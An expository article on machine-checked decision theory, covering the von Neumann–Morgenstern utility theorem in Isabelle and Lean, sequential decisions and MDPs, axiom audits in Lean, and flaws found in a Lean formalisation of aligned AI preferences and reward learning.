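# Machine-Checked Decision Theory: From One-Shot Choices to Sequential and Learning Agents

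## One-shot choices, sequential choices and machine-checked proofs

Decision theory is the mathematical study of what it means to choose well, and of which conditions on an agent's preferences force it to choose in a particular way. The best-known result dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's choices among gambles amount to maximising the average of some numerical score. Machine-checked decision theory is the same mathematics, written in a language that lets a computer program check every step of a proof. Economists came to such methods fairly late. Kerber, Lange and Rowat describe in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2018) how the work grew out of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting rules whose proofs Nipkow and Wiedijk checked by computer in the late 2000s, and then spread to auctions.

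A single choice among gambles is the easy case. Most agents worth studying, human or artificial, act repeatedly, and many learn as they go.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over them: one non-negative number for each outcome, adding up to 1. A preference relation compares lotteries, and $p \succsim q$ means that the agent finds $p$ at least as good as $q$. The preference is strict if $p \succsim q$ holds and $q \succsim p$ does not. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a real number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

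$$\mathrm{EU}(p,u) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$$

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes, best, middle and worst, which have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A lottery over them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has expected utility 0.5 · 10 + 0.3 · 5 + 0.2 · 0 = 6.5. An agent who maximises expected utility would choose this lottery over the certainty of the middle outcome, which has a utility of 5, despite the one-in-five chance of the worst outcome.

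The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts instead from the preference relation alone, with no numbers attached to the outcomes. If the relation meets a few conditions, called the preference axioms (transitivity is one of them), then there is a utility function for which $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when the expected utility of $p$ is at least that of $q$. The utilities describe the agent's choices, which it can make without calculating anything.

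### What changes when choices repeat

Sequential choices are usually represented as decision trees. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds these trees from choice nodes, chance nodes and final outcomes. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, while each branch at a chance node has a fixed probability. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node it might reach, and a tree and a strategy together determine a lottery over the outcomes.

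Suppose the agent from the example can take the middle outcome now or wait. If it waits, someone tosses a fair coin. Heads gives the agent the best outcome, and tails lets it choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst.

| Strategy | Probabilities of best, middle, worst | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take the middle outcome now | 0, 1, 0 | 5 |
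| Wait, and after tails take the middle outcome | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 7.5 |
| Wait, and after tails gamble | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 7 |

This tree has two features that a one-shot choice lacks. The agent's first action affects which options it has later, since taking the middle outcome at once removes the second choice. The agent also learns how the coin fell before it makes the second choice.

An expected-utility maximiser facing a finite tree with known probabilities can reduce the problem to a one-shot choice by listing the strategies, computing a lottery for each and picking the best. The agent planned to take the middle outcome after tails, and when tails comes up it still wants to, because 5 is more than 4. Agents with other kinds of preferences may reach the second choice and no longer want what they planned, which is a failure of dynamic consistency. The reduction also needs a finite tree, and many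 problems have no natural last step.

The standard model for decision problems that continue indefinitely is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, a delivery robot's state could be its location and battery charge, with a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered. An hour of charging earns no reward, but it lets the robot take routes that it couldn't take with a flat battery.

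A history is the record of the states or observations, actions and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives either the next action or a probability distribution over actions. The rule can use the whole history, but often it needs only the current state, as when the robot always recharges below 20%.

With no last step, the total reward can be infinite, and then comparing policies by their totals makes no sense. The usual fix is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the agent maximises the expected value of

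$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. The value function gives the expected discounted total for each starting state. Most proofs about it use the Bellman operator, which improves an estimate of the value function by looking one step ahead.

The utility in the 1944 theorem is assigned to a final outcome, whereas a reward is assigned to a single step. Adding up discounted rewards is only one way to score a whole history. Tarsney considers this a fairly specific assumption about what an agent wants, and avoids it by working with finite trees and an arbitrary utility function over outcomes. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries, and all that matters is that each of two houses gets exactly one parcel. This goal defines a valid utility function over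 histories, but no reward that depends only on location, charge and action can express it, because those variables don't record whether a house already has its parcel. The state would have to include that fact.

An agent that knows the transition probabilities and rewards can in principle work out its policy before it starts. A learner has to build up this knowledge from its own history, so the action it takes in a given state can change over time. The robot may try the short corridor at first and give it up after getting stuck there a few times. The learner still follows a single policy, but that policy maps histories to actions rather than states to actions, so a theorem about the best rule from states to actions does not automatically apply to it. Some theorems about learners instead establish that the learner's estimates converge to the right values with probability one. Others bound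 its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best member of a fixed comparison class.

### What a proof assistant does

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Agda. They have checked large theorems this way, including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

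The user writes definitions, then the statement of a theorem, then a proof. Definitions take more work than they do on paper. In Li's Lean code, a lottery is a function from outcomes to real numbers together with a proof that its values are non-negative and sum to 1. The values (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, meet these conditions. To define a mixture of two lotteries, say 60% of one and 40% of the other, Li has to prove that the result is also a lottery, a step most textbooks would cover in half a line.

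The user supplies the larger steps of the proof, and tools called tactics fill in the remaining logical steps. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that in Isabelle/HOL these tools can be large and even buggy without doing harm, because every theorem must pass through a small kernel that implements the rules of the logic. If a tactic produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the user gets an error message.

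*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, reasoning that two programs are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner wrote one with a machine-checked proof of its correctness.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later against four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims. The formal statement must be the right one. The code must compile. Its final theorem must be that same statement, which two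 independent tools confirmed. The proof must also be valid, which several checkers, including Breitner's, confirmed. Programs did nearly all of this work, but people checked the first criterion. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

### Two kinds of axiom, and what an audit finds

The word "axiom" has two meanings in this subject. A preference axiom is a condition on an agent, while a Lean axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Preference axioms are formalized in Lean as ordinary assumptions of a theorem. Li bundles them with the preference relation, so anyone applying the theorem to a particular relation must first prove that the relation satisfies them.

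A declared axiom is a statement that the user tells the proof assistant to accept without proof. Lean cannot check whether a declared axiom is consistent with the other axioms, and the *Axioms* chapter of its manual illustrates the danger by deriving 2 = 5 in one line from a false axiom. If a declared axiom is false, no theorem that depends on it can be trusted, whereas a theorem does not apply to an agent that violates one of its preference axioms.

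Fortunately Lean keeps track. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every declared axiom that the proof uses, whether directly or through some earlier theorem. Three of them turn up all over ordinary mathematics, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes them as benign:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from anything non-empty.
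- `Quot.sound`: related elements become equal when one forms a quotient.

Any other name on the list is worth checking. `sorryAx` marks a gap, usually where someone typed `sorry` in place of a proof they meant to finish later. The gap is easy to miss on screen, since Lean's editor puts a tick beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even if an earlier lemma has a gap. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, outside the kernel. Anything else is an axiom that somebody added.

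Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this audit on the five main theorems and found only the three standard axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project that automates the audit by attaching the expected list of axioms to each of its 56 declarations, so that a later change that introduces a new axiom triggers an error.

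However, a clean audit can make a result look stronger than it is. One theorem in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) characterises the preferences that rank lotteries by average utility. Li and colleagues prove the easy direction, from the utilities to the conditions on preferences, but include the hard direction, from the conditions to the utilities, as a named assumption in the theorem. The audit still prints only the three standard axioms, because an assumption in a theorem's statement is not a declared axiom. Li and colleagues warn about this, but a reader who read only the audit would think they had proved the hard direction.

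Nor does the audit have any bearing on whether the definitions are right. Imagine that someone defines an optimal policy as one whose value is at least as high as its own value, where they meant to write "as every other policy's". Every policy is now optimal, the proof takes one line, and the audit is spotless. Real mistakes are subtler but not rare. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over about 10,000 Lean problem statements from widely used test sets, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. (Some of the test sets overlap, so this is not an error rate.)

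Contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous. No agent with transitive preferences strictly prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, so one can prove anything about such agents, including that they maximise expected utility. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about repeating patterns with the assumption that no number smaller than *N* was a period of the pattern. Zero counted as smaller than *N*, and the definition made zero a period of every pattern, so nothing could satisfy the assumptions. A theorem can also be vacuous in a weaker sense, if its assumptions hold only for uninteresting agents, such as those indifferent between all outcomes.

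*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one partial remedy, which is to replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the same proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions most likely contradict each other. The project added this test after a reviewer found contradictory assumptions in a statement that had already passed as a faithful translation. A more reassuring remedy is to construct an example that satisfies all the assumptions, preferably one somebody cares about, and have the kernel check that too. Human readers still have to judge whether the definitions mean what their author intended. For a theorem about a learning agent, this includes the definitions of the agent, its environment, its reward, and the sense in which it "approaches" good behaviour.

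### The open problem

The open problem is to build a chain of machine-checked theorems from preferences to a running agent. Preference axioms for an agent that acts over time should yield a reward whose expected discounted total determines how the agent ranks policies. The reward should yield an optimal policy. A learner that starts without knowing its environment should approach that policy, and an executable program should implement the learner's rule. Researchers have studied each of these links separately. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, for instance, get from a reward to an optimal policy and on to executable code, but they take the reward and transition probabilities as given, so their work includes neither preference axioms nor a learner. To join the links, each theorem's conclusion must supply exactly what the next one assumes. A near match is enough on paper, but in a proof assistant even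 two standard definitions of the same notion are different objects until someone proves them equivalent.

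## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle and Lean

The one-shot theorem is the starting point, and it has at least two machine-checked versions. Parsert and Kaliszyk proved it in Isabelle/HOL in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), and Li published a Lean version in 2025. Both take nearly the same route from the preference axioms to a utility function. However, the continuity axiom in Li's paper is too strong. Together with the other axioms, it allows only an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries. The Isabelle version does not have this problem, and a small change to the Lean axiom fixes it.

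### The preference axioms

Write $p \succ q$ when the agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, and $p \sim q$ when it is indifferent, so that $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim p$ both hold. The mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ gives lottery $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and lottery $r$ otherwise. In the Isabelle version, the axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
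- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Continuity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \sim q$ for some $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 allowed.
- Independence: for any $r$ and any $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$, $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems, because the agent must be able to compare every pair of lotteries, and just two outcomes generate uncountably many lotteries.

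Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no probability of them is small enough to accept. An agent might rank three outcomes but choose between gambles by minimising the probability of the worst one, looking at the other two only to break ties. It prefers the middle outcome to a 99.9% chance of the best and a 0.1% chance of the worst, and to any other mixture of the two that gives the worst a nonzero probability. It switches only when the best outcome is certain. The threshold is therefore at 100%, but no mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle outcome. *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info, derives the existence of such a threshold from the other axioms and uses continuity only to add that the agent is indifferent at it.

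Independence means that a preference between two lotteries should depend only on the part where they differ. Li gives an example with three prizes, where $p$ = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and $q$ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Mixing 60% of each with 40% of $r$ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives (0.46, 0.22, 0.32) and (0.34, 0.16, 0.50). An agent that prefers $p$ to $q$ must also prefer the mixture containing $p$. If the prizes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, then $p$ and $q$ have expected utilities of 8.5 and 6, and the mixtures have 5.7 and 4.2. The gap shrinks to 60% of its original size, from 2.5 to 1.5, but the mixture containing $p$ still has the higher expected utility.

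### From the axioms to a utility function

Showing that an expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axioms takes only some algebra. Constructing the utility function from the axioms is harder. Parsert and Kaliszyk outline a proof of this harder direction in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, and Li's proof has the same plan.

The proof begins with mixtures of a better and a worse lottery. Suppose $p \succ r$. Then $p$ is strictly better than any mixture in which $r$ has some weight. To see this, mix both $p$ and $r$ with a share $\alpha$ of $p$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1. Mixing $p$ with itself just gives $p$ again, while mixing $r$ with $p$ gives $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$, so by independence

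$$p \succ \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r.$$

The same trick with $r$ as the common part shows that the mixture is strictly better than $r$ as long as $p$ has some weight, so more weight on $p$ is always better. For example, diluting a mixture that is 70% $p$ with more $r$ gives a mixture that is 30% $p$, which must be worse.

Since there are finitely many outcomes, some outcome $B$ is at least as good as every other outcome, and some outcome $W$ is at least as bad. Getting $B$ for certain is also at least as good as every lottery, because we can build any lottery by mixing sure outcomes one step at a time, and a mixture of two lotteries that are no better than $B$ is no better than $B$. By the same reasoning, $W$ is at least as bad as every lottery. If $B \sim W$, the agent is indifferent among all lotteries, and any constant utility function represents its preferences. Otherwise, $B \succ W$.

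In that case every lottery $p$ lies between $B$ and $W$, and by continuity there is a weight $\alpha$ with $\alpha B + (1-\alpha) W \sim p$. This weight is unique because increasing it makes the mixture strictly better. $U(p)$ denotes this weight, so $U(B) = 1$ and $U(W) = 0$. The utility $u(x)$ of an outcome $x$ is the value of $U$ at the lottery that gives $x$ for certain.

If an agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a fair coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, its utilities for the best, middle and worst outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0.

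These weights rank lotteries correctly, since $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when $U(p) \ge U(q)$. It remains to show that $U(p)$ is the expected value of $u$, which depends on linearity:

$$U(\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q) = \alpha\,U(p) + (1-\alpha)\,U(q)$$

By independence, replacing $p$ and $q$ in a larger mixture with the mixtures of $B$ and $W$ that match them doesn't change how good the whole is. Only $B$ and $W$ are left, and the total probability of $B$ is the right-hand side of the equation. Because the matching weight is unique, this probability must equal $U$ of the original mixture. Applying linearity repeatedly, until only lotteries that give a single outcome for certain are left, gives $U(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$.

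For the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this means replacing the 0.3 chance of the middle outcome with a 0.15 chance of the best and a 0.15 chance of the worst. The result is a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst, so $U$ is 0.65. For (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the same method gives a $U$ of 0.6, so the agent prefers the first lottery.

With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) had an expected utility of 6.5 rather than 0.65. Both scales represent the same agent. If $v$ is any other utility function for the same preferences, then $v$ must also treat $x$ as equivalent to its matching mixture of $B$ and $W$, so

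$$v(x) = \big(v(B)-v(W)\big)\,u(x) + v(W).$$

$v$ is a positive multiple of $u$ plus a constant, or a positive affine transformation of $u$. Multiplying by 10 gives (10, 5, 0), and multiplying by 20 and adding 5 gives (25, 15, 5). Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of transformation.

The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries as well as a ranking of outcomes, although Li at one point describes utility as an ordinal concept that captures rankings. For example, squaring the utilities (1, 0.5, 0) gives (1, 0.25, 0), which keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes what the agent would choose. The agent would originally have refused to give up a certain middle outcome for a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, but with the squared utilities it would accept.

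### How the two versions differ

| | Isabelle (Parsert and Kaliszyk) | Lean (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A probability mass function from Isabelle's library | A function to the real numbers, with proofs that its values are non-negative and sum to 1 |
| Outcomes | A finite, non-empty set inside a type that can be infinite | A finite, non-empty type |
| Independence | One condition, for ≿ in both directions | One condition for ≻ and another for ∼ |
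| Continuity | Some mixture is exactly as good as $q$ | Some mixture is strictly better than $q$, and another is strictly worse |
| From utility back to the axioms | All axioms | Independence, in the printed code |
| Uniqueness | Positive scaling only | Up to a positive affine change |

In Isabelle, a mixture is a random process that tosses a coin with probability $\alpha$ of heads, then draws from $p$ after heads and from $r$ after tails. The library guarantees that the result is a probability distribution, whereas Li has to prove this by hand. However, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), the February 2026 edition of the Isabelle entry, has to prove the usual formula for the probabilities of a mixture as a lemma.

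Li proves that the independence axioms are equivalent, although they look different. By completeness, the agent prefers $p$, prefers $q$ or is indifferent between them. Li's two conditions imply that in each case the mixtures are ranked the same way as $p$ and $q$, so the ranking of the mixtures also determines the ranking of $p$ and $q$.

Parsert and Li also differ in where they state their assumptions. In *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert starts with only completeness, transitivity and independence, and adds finiteness only when a proof needs a best and a worst outcome, and continuity only when it needs the matching weights. Readers can therefore see which lemmas hold without continuity. Li puts all the axioms in one structure, so even the lemmas that don't need continuity formally assume it.

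The Isabelle development proves more than the Lean one in one respect, since its main theorem is an "if and only if". It has almost 2,400 lines and over 120 lemmas. It does not prove the uniqueness theorem, only a lemma that multiplying utilities by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. The missing proof would probably be short, because the development already proves that the matching weight is unique.

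It also contains a theorem, `is_linear`, that is much weaker than its name suggests. For any given $p$, $q$ and $\alpha$, it establishes only that some function $u$ satisfies $u(\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q) = \alpha u(p) + (1-\alpha) u(q)$. The zero function satisfies this equation whatever the agent's preferences are. Parsert's proof does supply the right utility function, but the theorem's statement does not require $u$ to be related to the preferences. This weakness does not affect the main theorem, which uses a separate lemma about the actual utility function.

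### The problem with Li's continuity axiom

Li's axiom applies when $p \succsim q$, $q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$. It asserts that there are weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \quad\text{and}\quad q \succ \beta p + (1-\beta) r.$$

This is fine when $q$ lies strictly between $p$ and $r$. In Li's example, $p$ is a prize for certain, $q$ is a 60% chance of the prize, and $r$ is no chance of it. A 70% chance is better than $q$ and a 50% chance is worse, so $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ work.

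But the premises also hold when $q = p$. The axiom then gives a mixture of $p$ and $r$ that is strictly better than $p$ itself. For an agent that prefers the best outcome to the worst, this would mean that some gamble between the two, perhaps with a 10% chance of the worst, is strictly better than the best outcome for certain. Yet independence makes $p$ strictly better than every such mixture, as the start of the proof showed. This is a contradiction, so $p \succ r$ can never hold, for any $p$ and $r$. By completeness, the agent is indifferent among all lotteries. (Setting $q = r$ leads to the same conclusion through the other half of the axiom, which would make some mixture strictly worse than $r$.)

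An agent that is indifferent among all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms. It satisfies continuity and the strict half of independence because their premises never hold for it, and the remaining conditions are easy to check. The axioms are therefore consistent, and Li's existence theorem is true. The theorem is vacuous in the weaker sense that it applies only to an agent whose utility function is constant. Li's code contains such an agent, a placeholder for stock-market preferences that returns "true" for every comparison.

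A misprint seems unlikely, because the Lean excerpts in the paper's appendix apply the axiom to exactly these weak premises, and the code for computing utilities repeats the axiom in the same form. The proof that a matching weight exists also relies on the extra strength. It considers the set of weights for which the mixture of $p$ and $r$ is strictly better than $q$, and uses continuity to show that this set is non-empty. But the set should be empty when $q = p$ and $p \succ r$.

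Lean accepts all of this. An assumption that is too strong only makes a proof easier, and an audit lists only declared axioms. Later in the paper, Li reports checking that preferences generated by a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. The same check for continuity could have caught the mistake, because it would have failed for every utility function that isn't constant.

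Li presents excluding the weights 0 and 1 as an advantage because it avoids boundary cases where the mixture becomes trivial. But those cases cause the trouble, because the mixture that matches $q$ is $p$ itself, with weight 1, if $q = p$, and $r$ itself, with weight 0, if $q = r$.

The repair is to strengthen the premises:

$$\text{if } p \succ q \succ r, \text{ then } \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \succ \beta p + (1-\beta) r \text{ for some } \alpha, \beta \in (0,1).$$

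$q$ can no longer equal $p$ or $r$. artint.info uses the same strict premises, but its axiom's conclusion is indifference at a threshold. Every expected-utility maximiser satisfies the repaired version. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ have expected utilities of 10, 5 and 0, any $\alpha$ above 0.5 and any $\beta$ below 0.5 will work.

Li's existence proof then needs two extra cases, one for $q \sim p$, where the matching weight is 1, and one for $q \sim r$, where it is 0. If $q$ is strictly between $p$ and $r$, the original argument works on paper. Let $\alpha^*$ be the greatest lower bound of the weights whose mixture is strictly better than $q$. If the mixture at $\alpha^*$ were strictly better than $q$, continuity would give a smaller weight whose mixture was also better, which contradicts the choice of $\alpha^*$. If it were strictly worse, continuity would give a larger weight whose mixture was also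 worse. But some weight between the two gives a mixture better than $q$, which contradicts the rule that more weight on $p$ is better. The agent is therefore indifferent between $q$ and the mixture at $\alpha^*$. The lemmas about ordering mixtures do not use continuity, so their proofs should need no changes.

The Isabelle axiom passes the same test. When $q = p$, it requires a mixture exactly as good as $p$, which the weight 1 provides. When $q = r$, the weight 0 works. Parsert also proves that every preference relation with an expected-utility representation satisfies all the axioms, which is stronger evidence than these two cases. For example, the theorem shows that an expected-utility maximizer who assigns utilities 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes satisfies every axiom without being indifferent between the outcomes.

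Until Li's axiom is repaired, anything that extends the structure inherits the problem, including the paper's definition of an aligned AI system.

### What the theorem leaves out

Even with the right axioms, the theorem covers very little of what an agent does over time. An outcome can be a whole history, such as everything the delivery robot does in a day. If there are finitely many histories and the agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the axioms, each history gets a utility. But the axioms allow this utility to be any function of the history, not just a sum of rewards, discounted or otherwise.

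Both versions also leave out when the agent learns things, because a lottery records only the final probabilities. A 50% chance of getting a 60% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, is the same object as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove the general form of this equality as a lemma, before they introduce any preferences. If an agent would pay to hear the result of the first stage early, this definition of a lottery cannot express that preference, whatever the preference axioms. One could include the time of the news in the outcomes, but then the outcomes would describe more than prizes.

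Actions don't appear in the theorem either. Its preference relation ranks all lotteries, including those that no available action would produce. In the coin-toss tree, the theorem justifies comparing the three strategies by expected utility once someone has worked out the lottery for each. It doesn't model strategies themselves, or the possibility of reaching the second choice and reconsidering.

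The theorem is even further from covering learning. When the robot tries the short corridor and gets stuck, it learns something about which lottery that action leads to, but the theorem takes the probabilities of every lottery as known. If the robot's preferences change, the theorem applies separately before and after the change and gives two utility functions without relating their scales.

### Li's proposed extensions

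Li lists four directions for future work, none of which directly adds time or learning.

One is to relax independence, as in rank-dependent utility and prospect theory. Suppose an agent prefers the middle outcome for certain to an 80% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. If the chances of the middle and best outcomes are both divided by four, with the worst outcome filling the rest, independence requires the agent to prefer a 25% chance of the middle outcome to a 20% chance of the best. Many people choose the opposite in such cases. Rank-dependent utility can accommodate this by weighting outcomes by rank as well as probability. A machine-checked version would need a largely new proof, because both current proofs rely on independence from their first step, which compares a mixture with the two lotteries in it.

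Another extension would allow infinitely many outcomes, which Li notes would require measure theory. Parsert and Kaliszyk point out that the theorem extends to infinite sets, but did not formalise that case. Both current proofs use finiteness to find a best and a worst outcome, and an infinite set may have neither, as with unlimited amounts of money. Both also build each lottery by mixing finitely many guaranteed outcomes. Isabelle's probability mass functions can cover a countably infinite set, but a continuous distribution needs a more general definition. This extension matters for agents that act indefinitely, because even two possible observations per step generate uncountably many infinite histories.

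Li also wants to connect the theorem to machine-checked work on economic mechanisms and games. Parsert and Kaliszyk have a similar aim and mention Nash's theorem on equilibria in mixed strategies. When players randomise, each combination of strategies gives a lottery over outcomes, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies evaluating that lottery by its average utility.

The last direction is certified decision algorithms. The existence proof defines a utility as the greatest lower bound of a set of real numbers, which shows that the number exists but not how to compute it. A practical method would ask the agent to compare the middle outcome with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, then raise or lower the probability of the best outcome according to the answer, halving the range each time. Ten answers would determine the utility to within about 0.001. A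 certified version would include a machine-checked proof of that error bound for any agent whose answers satisfy the repaired axioms.

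## Lean definitions of aligned, reward-learning and exploring agents

Li goes on to apply the one-shot theorem to AI. Four Lean listings define an AI system with aligned preferences, a reward model that learns from comparisons, a policy that explores safely, and a program that recovers an agent's utilities from its answers. The accompanying text presents them as machine-checked guarantees for AI alignment and reinforcement learning. In fact the listings consist mostly of definitions, some of them placeholders, and one of the declared axioms is contradictory. (All of this concerns the code as printed in May 2025. Li may have corrected the repository since.)

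### Aligned preferences

The definition of an aligned AI extends the preference structure from the one-shot theorem. It adds a relation for human preferences, a set of catastrophic outcomes, a utility function that represents the AI's preferences, and two conditions: a safety constraint and a deference principle.

The code for the safety constraint contains no bound, although Li writes that the constraint establishes provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes. The constraint requires only that, for any lottery with a nonzero chance of a catastrophic outcome, the AI considers some lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so every AI satisfies the constraint, including one that prefers a catastrophe to every other outcome.

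Requiring a strictly better lottery would exclude an expected-utility maximiser that has a catastrophe at the top of its ranking. One that ranks a catastrophe second out of a hundred outcomes would still pass, because it prefers the best outcome for certain to any lottery that risks the catastrophe.

A much stronger condition would rank every lottery with no risk of catastrophe above every lottery with some risk. The repaired continuity axiom rules this out for any AI that cares which safe outcome it gets. If a good outcome, a fair one and a catastrophe have utilities of 10, 5 and −1,000,000, the AI prefers a gamble between the good outcome and the catastrophe to the fair outcome when the chance of catastrophe is below about 5 in a million. A designer who wants an absolute ban has to put it in a rule about which options the AI may choose, not in its preferences.

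The deference principle has a different problem, which is that it points the wrong way. The appendix describes a sensible rule: the AI should favour $p$ over $q$ if, in human eyes, $p$ beats everything that $q$ beats. But the code swaps $p$ and $q$ in the premise. With $\succsim_H$ for human preferences, the printed condition is:

$$\text{if } p \succsim_H r \text{ implies } q \succsim_H r \text{ for every } r, \text{ then } p \succsim q.$$

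Let $p$ be the outcome humans like least and $q$ the one they like most. Then $q$ beats everything that $p$ beats, so the AI must rank $p$ at least as high as $q$.

If humans maximise the expected value of a non-constant utility function $v$, the condition determines the AI's preferences almost completely. Whenever humans find two lotteries equally good, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI also finds them equally good. Its expected utility therefore depends only on the humans' expected utility, and never rises when theirs does. Since both are linear in the probabilities, the AI's utility function must be $-c\,v + d$ for some constants $c \ge 0$ and $d$. The AI therefore either has exactly the opposite preferences ($c > 0$) or is indifferent among all lotteries ($c = 0$).

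The continuity problem currently hides this one, because the printed continuity axiom rules out every AI except the indifferent one. That AI satisfies both the safety constraint and the deference principle, so an AI that doesn't care whether it causes a catastrophe counts as aligned with everybody, whatever they want. If someone repaired only the continuity axiom, the definition would admit AIs that want the opposite of what humans want.

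Swapping $p$ and $q$ back fixes the direction. The AI's utility function is then $c\,v + d$ with $c \ge 0$, so $c = 0$ is still allowed, which makes the AI indifferent between all options. Requiring the AI to strictly prefer whatever humans strictly prefer would rule this out, but it would also make the AI's preferences identical to theirs. A separate safety constraint would either follow from the human preferences or contradict them.

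The corrected principle also gives odd results where people have no preferences, a case Li means to allow, since the human preference relation needn't satisfy any axioms. Suppose nobody has compared $q$ with anything. Then there is no $r$ for which $q \succsim_H r$, so the premise holds for every $p$ and the AI must rank $q$ at the bottom. The printed version would rank it at the top. Neither seems a good way to treat an option that people haven't considered.

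### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers often train a reward model on people's stated preferences between two options. In the second listing, a dataset is a list of pairs $(p, q)$, where $p$ is the preferred lottery. A reward model consists of a utility function and a preference relation, which by default ranks lotteries by expected utility.

Li writes that such models provably satisfy the core rationality axioms under certain conditions on the data. In the code this claim is a declared axiom, and the appendix acknowledges that it has no proof. The axiom has three conditions:

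- Coverage: the dataset contains at least one pair.
- Consistency: the dataset never contains both $(p, q)$ and $(q, p)$.
- Fit: for every pair $(p, q)$ in the data, the model finds $p$ at least as good as $q$.

The axiom's conclusion is that the model's preferences are complete and transitive. Independence and continuity don't appear, though its name refers to compliance with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

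The axiom is false, because a default in Lean is only a default. Anyone who builds a reward model can replace the preference relation with another one that has nothing to do with the utility function. A contradiction then takes a few steps:

1. Let $p$ be the best outcome for certain and $q$ the worst outcome for certain. All that matters is that they are different lotteries.
2. Let the dataset be the single pair $(p, q)$. It isn't empty and doesn't contain $(q, p)$, so it meets the coverage and consistency conditions.
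3. Build a model with a utility of 0 for every outcome and a preference relation that holds for the pair $(p, q)$ and for no other pair. The model fits the data.
4. By the axiom, the model's preferences are complete, so $q \succsim q$.
5. But the relation holds only when the lottery on the left is $p$. So $q = p$, which contradicts the first step.

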